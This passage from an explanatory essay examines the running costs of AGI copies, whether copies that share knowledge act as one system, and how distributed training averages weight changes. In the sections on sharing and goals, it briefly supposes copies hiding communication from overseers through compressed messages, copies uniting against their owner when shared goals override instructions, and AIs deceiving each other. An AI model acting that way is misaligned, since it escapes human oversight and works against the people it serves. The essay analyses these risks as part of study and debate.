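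The price of a completed task would be the most useful number for judging whether copies would be nearly free, but the data on it are poor. Zhu reported a result for this price in the first version of his paper, in August 2026, but withdrew it in the November version. Three ways of calculating the annual trend give a rise of 36 per cent, a rise of 120 per cent and a fall of 38 per cent, and each estimate is too uncertain to show whether prices rose or fell. The firm that supplied the token counts measured each model only once, in the summer of 2026, so Zhu had to apply those counts to earlier months. He also cites an estimate by Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, but his own data cover only 14 of the 87 models behind that estimate, too few to test it.

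### Bills for the hardest problems

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test of five models on 68 unsolved problems associated with Paul Erdős. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose problems he considered both important and difficult. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with up to $300 and 72 hours per attempt, and a solution counted only if a computer could verify the proof. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, solved two problems, in attempts that cost $218 and $247. The other four models solved none. Astra's attempts at all 68 problems cost about $20,000 in total, or about $10,000 per solution.

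Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems at a total cost of over $220,000, or about $44,000 per problem solved. The successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each. Astra made 172 attempts on the other 63 problems without solving any.

The cost of a successful attempt measures the cost of a mathematician's work only if the buyer already knows which problems the model can solve. A research institute that doesn't know also has to pay for the failed attempts, as it does with human mathematicians, who hadn't solved these problems either. The cost also depends on luck. Astra solved one problem in all six of its attempts, but two others in only one attempt out of three.

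Progress was fast after that. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many of them in a release of more than 700 proofs by OpenAI. This progress doesn't show that the work had become cheap. Epoch AI calculated the cost of its own runs from the prices developers post for customers, and it had complained in September that AI companies disclosed little about how they obtained their best mathematical results, including how much compute they used.

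### What an agent costs per hour

For more ordinary work, such as software, the cost can be compared directly with a wage. Ord's December 2025 essay *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* uses a METR chart that shows how the length of task an AI agent can complete grows with its budget. An agent here is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor. For a given budget, Ord takes the longest task the agent completes with a 50% success rate and divides the budget by the hours a person would need for that task. This gives the agent's cost per hour of equivalent human work.

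At their most economical, the agents cost from $0.40 an hour (Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5) to $40 an hour (OpenAI's o3), compared with $120 an hour for the human engineers. But the hourly cost rises steeply as tasks approach the limit of what a model can do. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour on 90-minute tasks, the longest it could manage.

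Over a working year of 2,000 hours, these rates would make *m* $800 for the cheapest agents, $26,000 for GPT-5 on the shorter tasks, $240,000 for GPT-5 on the longer ones and $700,000 for o3. The engineer would cost $240,000, so GPT-5 would be much cheaper on the shorter tasks but save nothing on the longer, harder ones.

The agents also fail half the time at these rates. If failures are cheap to spot and each retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt, a success costs double the figure above. It costs more if an expert has to check the work. But the prices for OpenAI's models were estimates based on an older model, and Ord suspects they were several times too high. That weakens the claim that GPT-5 cost as much as a person, but not the finding that costs rise with task length.

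Much of what an agent reads is repeated, because at each step the model needs everything it has already seen. In the coding tasks studied in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), about 90 per cent of the tokens at the lowest reasoning effort were context that the agent had already sent. The provider stored its earlier calculations for that context and charged about a tenth of the price of fresh input, so these tokens made up only 27 per cent of the bill. New output was less than 4 per cent of the tokens but 54 per cent of the bill. However, reducing output to save money can make the agent fail more often. Given only a raw description of one software fault, the agent fixed it 47 per cent of the time at low effort and 99 per cent at high effort.

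Epoch AI's reply to Ord points out that he considered only models that were among the best when they came out, so his analysis doesn't show how quickly the same work gets cheaper later. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million tokens to score about 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed only 5 million tokens to match that score. Each token cost nearly three times as much, but the total cost fell to about a third. At that rate the cost would fall about fivefold in a year, and Epoch AI estimates that the general trend is very roughly 5-fold to 10-fold a year.

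Epoch AI has doubts about that trend. Cheap models trained to imitate expensive ones tend to do better on benchmarks than their general ability would justify. There may also be a size below which a model can't handle varied work. Ord's and Epoch AI's positions are compatible, since Ord describes what new abilities cost when they first appear and Epoch AI describes what they cost later.

### Cost to the owner and price to everyone else

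Nearly all of these figures are prices, but an AGI's owner would pay the cost of running it instead. Price and cost can be close when companies compete to sell the same model, because competition keeps their margins down. Erdil compared his estimates with what companies charged in 2024 to run Llama 3, a model whose weights Meta had published. The larger version cost customers about $0.90 per million tokens, less than twice the cost of renting the chips. The developer of a closed model has no rival seller of that model, and outsiders can't see its costs. Zhu warns that subsidies and strategic pricing may push list prices far from cost, and that discounts for large customers aren't public.

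Low running costs help an owner most while it has spare capacity. Once customers want all its chips, it gives up a sale at the market price for each copy it runs for itself.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable chips can run as many copies as those chips can hold. The developer can no longer limit the number of copies or charge for each one. Gundlach and colleagues found that these open-weight models offered the best value at low and medium prices, while closed models mostly had the top scores. They estimated that open models take between a few months and a year to match the frontier. If the first AGI is a closed model, its owner may therefore be the only one able to copy it for a while.

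People who run open-weight models still have to pay for hardware, and a person who runs a single copy at home loses the benefit of batching. By Verma's figures, an H100 used by one person costs about 126 times as much per token as one serving a full batch. Most people would do better to rent the open model from a company that can keep its machines busy.

### How supply limits the number of copies

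However much money an owner has, it can't add copies faster than suppliers can provide chips and power. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. That is very fast for heavy industry, but a developer that wanted ten times as many copies next month would still have to take most of the chips from other users. A new one-gigawatt data centre, which draws enough power for roughly a million American homes, takes about two years to build.

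Computing power per dollar improves only about 1.5-fold a year, so buyers have to spend about 70 per cent more each year to sustain the recent growth in chip sales. The compute used to train the largest language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, twice as fast as recent chip sales. If both trends continued, training would take a growing share of the world's chips and leave a smaller share for running copies.

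When demand exceeds supply, a provider has to raise its prices, make customers wait or limit how much each can use. The flat prices Zhu found in early 2026 might reflect such a shortage. They might equally mean that developers released few cheap models in those months, and his data can't separate the two.

### What is practically free

On two-hour tasks, GPT-5 cost as much as an engineer at $120 an hour. If that cost fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year, it would be $12 to $24 an hour after one year and $1.20 to $4.80 after two. At Zhu's slower rate, it would still be about $43 after two years. On the faster trend, which fits the measurements of whole tests better, ability that is about two years old could fairly be called "practically free" compared with a professional's salary. Year-old ability would be cheap but still a noticeable expense, except on easy tasks, where some agents cost less than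 a dollar an hour from the start.

Frontier systems are not nearly free to run. Using a new model for the hardest tasks it can do has sometimes cost as much as paying a person to do them, and the first AGI will be a frontier system when it first runs. Later copies would be cheaper, but a million of them working 2,000 hours a year at $1.20 an hour would still cost $2.4 billion a year, and the owner would also have to obtain enough chips to run them.

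## Arguments about whether copies that share knowledge are one system

An owner who paid for a million copies of the first AGI would have a million workers, but people disagree about whether those workers would also be a million separate agents. This debate began long before chatbots existed.

In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote of minds that could communicate at variable bandwidth and could copy and merge parts of themselves. In a 2008 debate, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about whether AIs from different teams could exchange what they had learned. Hanson's post "Shared AI Wins" argued that AIs that could share would have the advantage, while Yudkowsky doubted that one design could make much use of another's content. Copies of a single model largely avoid this difficulty because they represent information in the same way.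 The case for calling AGIs one system is therefore much stronger for copies of one model than for AGIs from rival developers. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses memory sharing between digital minds and uses the term "collective superintelligence" for a system of many smaller minds that together far outperform people.

### Hinton's 10,000 people and Patel's automated firm

The best-known version of the claim is Hinton's. A Slovenian newspaper article, Slovenske novice's *»Boter umetne inteligence« opozarja*, traces it to a 2023 BBC interview in which he compared chatbots to 10,000 people who all automatically know whatever any one of them learns. In a Toronto lecture that October, *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton (2023) explained the mechanism by contrasting digital computers, which can run exactly the same model on many machines, with brains,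 whose knowledge dies with them. His abstract for a talk of the same title describes thousands of identical agents that study thousands of different datasets and share what they learn by averaging the changes to their weights. He says this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

He has since described the same process on Alex Kantrowitz's podcast, calling it "very democratic" because every copy contributes to the average. CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage* transcribes the passage.

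This accurately describes training, but the copies aren't doing anyone's job during training. A thousand copies working in a thousand offices could become one system this way only if the same thing happened while they worked.

*What fully automated firms will look like*, which Patel developed in 2025 with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, describes a hypothetical company whose AI copies pool what they learn. A central AI, modelled on Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai, constantly sends out specialised copies of itself and reabsorbs their knowledge. Copies replace all 30,000 of Google's middle managers, review every change to the company's code and answer every customer. Patel expects no conflict of interest between the company and its staff, and almost no misunderstandings, because the copies exchange internal states instead of words. The rest of the essay sounds much more confident than his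 own estimate, which is only a 25 per cent chance that this roughly describes how such firms will work. That estimate covers the whole picture, not knowledge sharing alone.

### The argument in steps

People who hold the one-system view seldom set out the whole argument. It seems to go roughly like this:

1. The copies run on the same weights.
2. Whatever one copy learns, the others soon know.
3. Agents with the same knowledge and the same goals make the same decisions.
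4. So the copies are one agent.

The argument also depends on the copies having the same goals. Identical weights may make that more likely, but sharing knowledge doesn't cause it.

### How alike the copies would be

"Copies of the same model" can mean several things. In a comment on Richard Ngo's essay *AGIs as collectives* (2020), Donald Hobson lists nine degrees of similarity between two AIs. The most similar are identical to the last bit, including their memory. Less similar AIs have the same weights but share only an earlier part of their memory, or no memory at all. Others were trained separately from a common starting point, so even their weights differ. The least similar have different designs.

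The copies' contexts differ as soon as they start work. If an owner also gives a copy extra training for its job, its weights change too. Patel expects this to happen often. He thinks skills and tacit knowledge take up a lot of a model's weights, so a copy that runs a data centre would specialise in that. Facts take up much less space. According to Patel, Llama-7B, which has 7 billion weights, already contains more knowledge about both particle physics and leaking drains than any non-expert has. If human-level intelligence needs a trillion weights, 7 billion would be only 0.7 per cent of the total, so a plumber copy could store the physicist's facts in a tiny share of its weights.

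The plumber and the physicist would then know many of the same facts but have different weights and skills. Genewein and colleagues say that homogeneous AI instances can share averaged weight changes, but these two would not be homogeneous. Patel allows for other methods, including editing the weights directly to insert a particular insight. Still, his firm would have to give up some of the uniformity that makes sharing easy if it wants specialists.

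A March 2026 article in OhmyNews, a South Korean news site, objects to Hinton's phrase "exactly the same" on other grounds. Large parallel calculations can give slightly different results on different machines, depending on how the hardware rounds numbers, which driver it runs and the order it schedules operations in. This is true but matters little here, because two copies whose arithmetic differs in the last decimal place can still use the same weights file. Copies will differ far more if one has spent a month on tax returns and the other on bridge design.

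### Whether what one copy learns reaches the rest

The main complaint in OhmyNews is that Hinton gives the public the impression that deployed models learn in real time. The language models people use today don't, since developers freeze the weights between versions. A chatbot seems to learn from a user because the software stores earlier conversations and puts them back into the context. To turn a day's conversations into new weights, a developer would have to filter out jokes, errors and malicious input, compute the changes and send the result to every server. Data from different servers might also push the same weight in opposite directions.

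This is a fair correction to the picture of 10,000 people who learn things at the same moment, but it is less persuasive as an argument that copies can't share what they learn. Different batches of data also pull weights in opposite directions in ordinary training, and developers deal with this by averaging the changes, although the average may not preserve both lessons. The OhmyNews writer also bases part of his case against real-time learning on a chatbot's answers, and concedes that he may be reading Hinton too literally. A developer could release new weights every night if the training worked and was worth the expense.

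Some people expect much more than nightly updates and imagine that an AGI which has mastered contract law could transfer the relevant weights like a file, giving the receiver years of experience in milliseconds. Others compare this to copying a function from one computer program into another, where the copying is easy but making the function work takes effort, and the function may bring a security flaw with it. Solving continual learning could even make instant sharing harder. If each copy's weights change as it works, the copies become less alike, and a change that helps one may not suit another.

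The same disagreement arises over fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a finished model to a task. The post *we are headed into an extreme compute overhang* argues that AGIs from the same model would collaborate better than people because any fine-tune can be applied to all of them. A reader replied that this works only if separate fine-tunes can be combined. Training on one task slightly damages performance on others, so a million fine-tuned models probably can't be merged into one model of the same size that does all million tasks equally well. Both could be right, because applying one fine-tune to every copy is easy even if combining many different ones is hard.

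Copies might not need to change their weights, however, if a summary of what they learn is enough. Most people become competent in a new job within six months to three years. Part of what they learn in that time is general professional skill, which an AGI would already have. The rest is mostly about who their clients and colleagues are and what they want, and a few pages of notes might cover most of it. On this view, what copies learn at work is small enough to share, and the best general models already outperform specialised ones at almost everything.

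The reply is that those models don't do everything at once. Each task needs its own context, and a copy that takes in other copies' contexts will eventually run out of room. Both sides nearly agreed that a single model could learn any job quickly, but they disagreed about whether it could also hold the knowledge of every job at once. That depends on whether the amount of important local knowledge grows faster than a model's capacity to absorb it, and neither side offered a measurement. For an owner who only wants cheap labour, a model that can learn any job quickly is enough. But the one-system argument requires each copy to have all the others' knowledge, or at least to find the right piece when it matters, and a copy that searches shared notes will miss relevant knowledge it doesn't search for.

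A complete record of one copy's decisions can also mislead another copy. Genewein and colleagues note that watching someone else's decisions may not give a learner enough information about causes. For example, a hospital copy might give a strong drug only to patients who look very ill, without recording how they looked. Another copy might study the records, find that patients on the drug died more often, and conclude that the drug is dangerous. The first copy would avoid this mistake because it knows why it gave those patients the drug.

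### Reasons to share less

Owners might not want every copy to receive everything. Patel suggests in a footnote to his essay that copies may do better to communicate in tokens, because putting a thought into a short message forces the sender to work out what matters. Genewein and colleagues report a related argument by the computer scientist Neil Lawrence. He argues that people have to build abstract models of the world and of each other because they can take in and pass on very little information compared with how much their brains process, while machines that can exchange raw data may never need to. Training on human writing seems to give models at least some of these abstractions, but Genewein and colleagues consider it unclear whether that is enough.

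*AGIs as collectives* gives a safety reason for narrow channels. If copies have to communicate in a standard language at a limited rate, people have a better chance of following what they are doing. But Hobson points out that limited message space gives copies an incentive to compress their messages, and a perfectly compressed message looks like random noise to anyone who doesn't know the code.

Confidentiality may limit sharing more than any of this. A developer that rents copies to two competing law firms can't let the copies pool what they learn about the firms' clients. A copy's private reasoning, its instructions and its user's preferences may also be secret from other copies. Patel's picture of free exchange therefore fits copies inside one company much better than copies of a popular model used by different customers, even though those could be just as similar to each other.

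### Same knowledge, different goals

Even if every copy knew everything the others knew, the copies could still pursue different goals. For example, two copies of one model could represent the buyer and the seller of the same house.

One reply is that these are only assigned tasks, and that the copies still share whatever goals training gave them. That may be true, but whether they act as one system would then depend on whether they follow their instructions or their shared goals when the two conflict, and we can't infer that from their shared knowledge. If copies always follow their instructions, an observer would predict the buyer's copy and the seller's copy better by treating them as separate agents. If their shared goals override the instructions, the copies could be opponents over the price of the house and allies in a dispute with their owner.

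Ngo's essay is one of the few to take both possibilities seriously. He expects owners to make many copies of an AGI and put them in contact, because sharing new knowledge makes them more productive. He calls the group a "collective AGI", a term he chose to match Bostrom's usage. Its members may start out identical, but each is generally intelligent and may have large goals of its own, and they cooperate when it suits them. Ngo thinks such a group would probably pursue goals less consistently than a single AGI of equal intelligence, since its members may want different things. But he allows that competition between members might instead push the whole group towards dangerous behaviour, much as competition between companies has made humans more dangerous to chimpanzees.

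More communication won't necessarily settle conflicts of this kind. Optimists about AI coordination point out that AIs could read each other's source code, and so trust each other more than people can. That would help two AIs coordinate if their goals closely match, but otherwise each could use what it learns about the other to deceive it. For the same reason, AGIs may still have a use for contracts and prices. People write contracts partly because they can't verify each other's promises. AGIs would need some way to verify promises before they could do without contracts, and copies of one model wouldn't automatically have one if they worked for different owners.

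Even copies with good intentions can get in each other's way. For example, a thousand navigation assistants with information on the state of every road could each try to get a driver home by the same empty side street. The street would jam, even though each assistant's advice was reasonable given the information it had.

### Why deciding alike is not the same as acting together

The traffic jam also shows a problem with moving from "the same decisions" to "one agent". Suppose a thousand copies face a thousand equally important tasks, with the same knowledge, the same goal and no plan for dividing the work. If they reason identically, they all choose the same task and leave 999 undone. If each picks a task at random, the expected number that at least one copy picks, for *N* copies and *N* tasks, is

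*N* × (1 − (1 − 1/*N*)^*N*)

With *N* = 1,000 this comes to about 632. The other 368 tasks go undone while some copies duplicate each other's work.

Copies can easily divide up work if the copies and tasks are numbered and each copy does the task that matches its number, so that copy 17 does task 17. All the tasks get done, but only because each copy has information about itself, its number, that leads it to act differently from the others. A group that acts like a single competent agent will therefore contain members that behave differently. An observer could still predict the behavior of the group as a whole from its plan.

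The same problem affects an analogy that supporters of the one-system view sometimes use, that an AGI would no more trade with its copies than the left half of a brain trades with the right. Some critics doubt the claim about brains, since different parts of a person may well pursue different aims and strike something like bargains. But even if the two halves cooperate perfectly, it is because they grew up connected, in one body, with different jobs. They don't hold identical contents, and nobody can hire them out to different employers. If the copies in a firm cooperated that well, much of the reason would be how the firm had organised them.

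### What would make many agents one

Hobson offers two tests for whether AIs are separate agents. The first is whether they have different final goals, so that a game theorist could sensibly model them as players. If one AI randomises its actions to stop another from predicting them, the two are separate. The second test is to imagine cutting every cable between two groups of computers. If both groups would keep pursuing goals, they were already two agents.

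The tests give opposite answers for copies of an AGI. A million copies with one goal would count as a single agent by the standard of goals. But each copy can do a person's job on its own and would keep working if disconnected from the others, so by the standard of independence there are a million agents. Hobson himself doubts that there is a sharp line between one AI and many, and compares the question to deciding which icy bodies in the solar system count as planets.

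Philosophers who study group agency have a more useful test, because it is based on how the group works. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit treat an agent as something that represents its surroundings, has aims, and acts on its representations to achieve those aims. A company can meet this description, and Genewein and colleagues suggest that a fully automated corporation could too.

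A classic puzzle in this literature shows how a group's beliefs can differ from those of its members. Suppose three copies must decide whether to release a software update. They agree that it should go out if the repair works and old files still open, but not otherwise. Each has run different tests.

| | The repair works | Old files still open | Release the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
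| Copy B | Yes | No | No |
| Copy C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each copy's are consistent. The group believes that the repair works and that old files still open, yet it votes against releasing the update, after agreeing that those two conditions were enough. A group can't reliably act as one agent just by adding up its members' opinions, so it needs some other procedure. It could vote on the two conditions and draw the conclusion from the result. It would then release the update even though two of its three members were against it, and that decision would belong to the group in a sense in which it doesn't belong to most of the members.

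If the copies had pooled their tests first, they would probably have given the same answers and avoided the problem. Sharing knowledge therefore brings a group closer to being one agent by removing disagreements, but it provides no way to settle those that remain because a test was confidential, a note went unread or two copies had different instructions. A group with a good procedure for settling disagreements could act as one agent even if its members knew quite different things, as the members of a well-run company do.

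Training the copies as a unit would be another way to bind them together. Ngo contrasts a collective with a single AGI whose parts fit together closely because a developer has trained them together on one objective. He thinks this close fit is why a person with a brain twice the size would be much more intelligent than two ordinary people working together. The members of a collective fit together less closely, and the collective can redesign its own rules and structure more easily than a single mind can redesign itself.

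The looser connections between members also make a collective harder to correct. A developer who wants to give a single AGI new goals can retrain it the way it was first trained. With a collective, it may be hard to tell which member deserves credit for a good result. Ngo also cites work by Sunehag and colleagues (2017) showing that when one agent starts to learn a new skill, it may disrupt the others for a while, and it learns from the drop in reward to stop trying. So a group might not respond to training as a single agent would, even if it otherwise acted like one.

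### Two forms an AI society might take

Genewein and colleagues describe two ways large numbers of advanced AIs might organise themselves. One is a "super-collective" of many similar instances that continuously share knowledge and cooperate closely, which they compare to the Borg in *Star Trek*. The other is a shifting population of very different specialists and generalists that interact through something like a market.

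The collective could use central planning much more than human organisations do. Companies have layers of managers partly because a chief executive can talk to only a few people a day. An AGI with enough compute could in effect talk to every employee, gather what they know and give each of them detailed instructions. Agents could instead divide up tasks through a market, using auctions and prices, so that no central mind would need to know all this. The system as a whole might then solve problems that none of its members understood. Genewein and colleagues expect both forms to arise, and think it is more useful to ask which will arise in which circumstances.

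Much depends on whether making copies different is useful enough to justify making them harder to merge. Human groups gain from working in parallel and from having specialists who can do things the others can't. Similar copies can work in parallel, but Genewein and colleagues leave open whether a group of instances of one language model can gain anything beyond that. They observe that today's AI agents often specialise only superficially, with little more than a different prompt for the same general model, and that the gains often come from doing more things at once. If that remains true, owners will have little reason to pay for variety. If deeper specialisation saves a lot of compute, owners who want that saving will have to accept copies that are harder to merge.

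Developers have repeatedly built specialised systems for medicine or law, only for the next general model to beat them. This is a good reason to expect one model to do most jobs, but it doesn't show that copies of that model would act as one system. A buyer and a seller in a market can both run on the same model, and they will still bargain against each other.

Patel comes closest to predicting a single mind, but he too expects firms to compete in a market. He starts from the economist Ronald Coase's idea that companies exist because organising work internally can be cheaper than arranging every piece of it with outsiders. If copies communicate almost perfectly, internal organisation becomes much cheaper, and companies should grow. He doesn't conclude that one company must absorb the whole economy, because a planner inside a firm can convince itself that a bad plan is working, and profits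 and losses provide a check from outside, though a slow one. He imagines very large firms competing with each other, each of which may look like a single mind. He also expects a worse conflict of interest between shareholders and the AIs that run a firm, because the AIs would know everything about the firm and the shareholders almost nothing.

In the comments on his own essay, Ngo gave further reasons to doubt that everything would end up in one system. Wei Dai had argued that AGI would greatly increase economies of scale. Ngo replied that he suspected differences in intelligence between AGIs would matter more than savings on coordination. He also thought people would object to handing all their resources to one AGI without knowing whether it would do what they wanted. Making every AGI loyal to the same person would amount to making that person a dictator, and it would be hard to persuade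 others to agree. So even if a super-collective were the most efficient arrangement, people with the power to prevent it might prefer several AGIs that could monitor each other.

A collective that shares everything also spreads its mistakes. Genewein and colleagues list among the open problems how to protect groups of AGIs from members that send false information and from "persuasion cascades", in which agents convince one another in turn. If a collective updates its weights every night, a false lesson that gets past the filter will be in every copy by the next day, whereas in a market of varied agents it would have to convince agents with different training and different interests.

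## How fast copies can send each other what they know

Copies can become one system by sharing what they learn only if they can share it as fast as they learn it. Whether they can depends mostly on what they send. A full set of weights is hundreds of millions of times larger than a note, and the internal states that the note produces in a model fall in between.

### Size, bandwidth and delay

The time needed to send something over a network is

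time = size ÷ bandwidth + delay

Bandwidth is the number of bits a link carries each second, and delay is the time one bit takes to arrive. A byte is eight bits, so a trillion weights at one byte each make 8 trillion bits. A link that carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits) a second would send them in 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.

The table leaves out the delay. Its slowest link runs at 60 megabits a second, the typical upload speed given in Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*. The internal states take up 1.4 megabytes a token, as in the hypothetical 30-billion-weight model used earlier to show how context fills memory.

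| What one copy sends | Size | At 60 megabits a second | At 1 gigabit a second | At 100 gigabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 1,000-token note, as text | 4 kilobytes | 0.5 milliseconds | 0.03 milliseconds | Under 0.001 milliseconds |
| The internal states for the same note | 1.4 gigabytes | 3 minutes | 11 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| A small add-on to the weights | 1 gigabyte | 2 minutes | 8 seconds | 0.08 seconds |
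| A trillion weights | 1 terabyte | 37 hours | 2.2 hours | 80 seconds |

Nearly all the time it takes copies to send each other text is latency, the delay before data starts to arrive. Light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a signal needs at least 28 milliseconds to get from London to New York and 85 from London to Sydney, and a reply takes as long again. Engineers can shorten this much only by straightening the cable or using something other than glass. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, put round trips at tens to hundreds of milliseconds on the internet and a few microseconds between machines in a data centre. They also put internet links at hundreds of megabits a second and data-centre links at hundreds of gigabits.

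A delay of a tenth of a second hardly matters when one copy writes to another, because writing a 1,000-token note at 50 tokens a second takes 20 seconds. The delay matters a great deal when copies have to exchange numbers after every step of a calculation, as they do in training.

### How copies average what they learn

Hinton's claim depends on the copies averaging their gradients, the changes to the weights computed from each copy's data. In ordinary training the copies do this at every step, so their weights stay identical.

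Suppose a model has only two weights, and two copies of it train on different data. Copy A's data would change the weights by (+0.4, 0), and copy B's by (0, −0.2). If both copies apply the average, (+0.2, −0.1), each learns something from both sets of data but makes only half of each change. If copy A trains on the same data again, the remaining change to the first weight is 0.2, and averaging halves it to 0.1. After five rounds, the first weight has changed by 97 per cent of the original 0.4.

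When a thousand copies average their changes, a lesson that only one copy learned shrinks to a thousandth of its size. It would then take about 3,000 rounds to make 95 per cent of the change. This seldom matters when a developer trains a model on a large body of text, because anything important turns up in many copies' data. It would matter for a fact that one copy learned from one client. The developer could add the changes instead of averaging them, which would preserve both lessons in the two-copy example. But if a thousand copies each made the same change of +0.4, the sum would be +400, which would wreck the model.

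Averaging the copies' weight changes cancels those in opposite directions. If one copy learns to write dates the British way for its client and another learns the American way for its own, their changes to the same weight may be +0.4 and −0.4. These average to zero, so both lessons are lost even though each was correct.

In a real model with billions of weights, most changes neither agree nor conflict. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that after copies had trained separately for a short while, their changes were almost at right angles to each other, like those of copies A and B. If *M* such changes each have length *R*, their sum is about *R*√*M* long by Pythagoras's theorem, and their average is about *R*/√*M* long. Averaging the changes from sixteen copies would therefore move the weights only about a quarter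 as far as one copy's change would.

To remedy this, the team averaged the directions and the lengths separately, then stretched the result back to the average length. Each of 16 equal lessons then keeps a quarter of its strength instead of a sixteenth. In a test with 16 copies of a 2-billion-weight model, applying this method to most of the weights raised the average score on text benchmarks from 52.7 to 54.5 and on image benchmarks from 28.2 to 33.6. With eight copies, the gains were smaller and less consistent.

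### Training that synchronises rarely

Ordinary gradient averaging is too slow over the internet. Gradients take up about as much space as the weights, and the usual way of averaging them sends roughly twice that amount over each participant's link. For a model with 8.6 billion weights at two bytes each, that is about 34 gigabytes a step, which takes 15 minutes at 300 megabits a second, while a data centre finishes a step in under a second. Epoch AI estimates that training a 671-billion-weight model this way would take 5,000 years at 60 megabits a second.

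Developers can avoid most of the traffic by letting the copies train alone for a while. In DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", each copy starts from the same weights, takes, for example, 100 steps on its own data, and calculates how far its weights have moved. The copies average these movements and apply the result to the weights they all started from, with some momentum carried over from earlier rounds. They then repeat the process from the new weights. Communicating once every 100 steps cuts the traffic 100-fold. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, found that eight copies trained this way did as well as eight that synchronised at every step, with 500 times less communication. The method also worked well when the copies had different kinds of data, so it may also suit copies that do different jobs.

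Decoupled DiLoCo, a successor, divides the weights into 24 fragments and sends one in the background at each step. A central machine merges whatever has arrived without waiting for slow or broken groups of chips. In a simulation of a 5-billion-weight model spread over eight data centres, ordinary training needed links of 198 gigabits a second to keep the chips busy 95 per cent of the time, while Decoupled DiLoCo needed 0.84 gigabits a second, or 236 times less.

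The team also trained a 12-billion-weight model on eight groups of chips in four regions of the United States. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the links between the groups carried 2 to 5 gigabits a second. Training ran at about the same speed as when all eight groups were in one data centre, while ordinary averaging over the same distance was 10 to 20 times slower, or worse. The team calls this comparison somewhat contrived, because anyone planning a large run would reserve more bandwidth.

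The loss of quality was small. At 9 billion weights, the largest size with published scores, models trained with Decoupled DiLoCo averaged 68.0 on text benchmarks and 55.3 on image benchmarks, compared with 67.8 and 56.2 for ordinary training. Rounding each number from 16 bits to 4 before sending it raised the model's error by 0.09 per cent, but rounding to 2 bits raised it by 32 per cent.

These methods reduce traffic by letting the copies' weights differ between exchanges, whereas the one-system argument assumes that the weights stay identical. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team describes this as deliberate, because copies that must stay identical all have to stop whenever one fails. In its simulation of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, there was more than one failure a minute. Chips training in lockstep spent 58 per cent of their time on useful work, compared with 88 per cent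 for chips split into eight loosely connected groups. If a million copies learned as they worked, their owner would also have to choose between keeping them identical and letting the rest continue when one failed.

### The largest models trained over the internet

Several groups have used methods of this kind on machines they didn't own. The Decoder's *AI startup Prime Intellect trains first distributed LLM across three continents* covers an early example, INTELLECT-1. In *Covenant-72B* (2026), Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues describe the largest finished model with published test results, which they trained with volunteers paid through a blockchain. Cruz's *Orion-100B* covers only the early stages of a larger run. Avraham and colleagues trained Pluralis-8B mostly on consumer graphics cards, none of which held the whole model.

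| Model | Weights | Training text | Machines | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion tokens | Up to 14 groups of 8 GPUs, on three continents | Computing 82% of the time |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion tokens | 330 machines over 40 days | 63% of a data centre's efficiency |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion tokens | Up to 20 groups of 8 GPUs at a time | Computing 94.5% of the time |
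| Orion-100B | 100 billion | Early stages only | 48 single GPUs | About 65% of a data centre's speed |

The speeds measure different things, so they don't rank the projects. Training "over the internet" may also use machines in only one country. Cruz describes Orion-100B's machines as globally distributed, but TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* places them in five data centres in the United States. The rival company 0G claims a still larger figure. Its *DiLoCoX 107B decentralized AI training* gives 107 billion weights and 357 times less communication than ordinary averaging, but describes a general training framework rather than a single finished model.

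In Covenant-72B, each group trains for 30 steps and then sends only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes. It uses 2 bits for the size of each change and 12 for its position, so the 64 changes take 896 bits. Sending all 4,096 at 32 bits each would take 131,072 bits, about 146 times as many. The group keeps a record of what it left out and adds most of it to the next round, which probably helps explain why 2 bits were enough here.

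Lidin and colleagues report 70 seconds of communication for every 20 minutes of computing, on links of no more than 500 megabits a second for downloads and 110 for uploads. The messages seem too large for that. One compressed update for 72 billion weights is about 2 gigabytes, and downloading 20 of them at 500 megabits a second would take over ten minutes. The figures would roughly fit if the limit applied to each GPU rather than to each group of eight. Even if communication took ten minutes a round, the groups would spend about two thirds of their time computing, so the method would still work.

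On MMLU, a broad test of exam questions, Covenant-72B scored 67.1 per cent. Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained in a conventional data centre on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Covenant-72B scored 80.6 and LLaMA-2-70B scored 84.3. The two models were trained on different text, so these scores can't isolate the effect of training over the internet, but they suggest that it isn't large. Other projects have done much worse. An unfinished 40-billion-weight model called Consilience scored 24.2 on MMLU, about what guessing would get.

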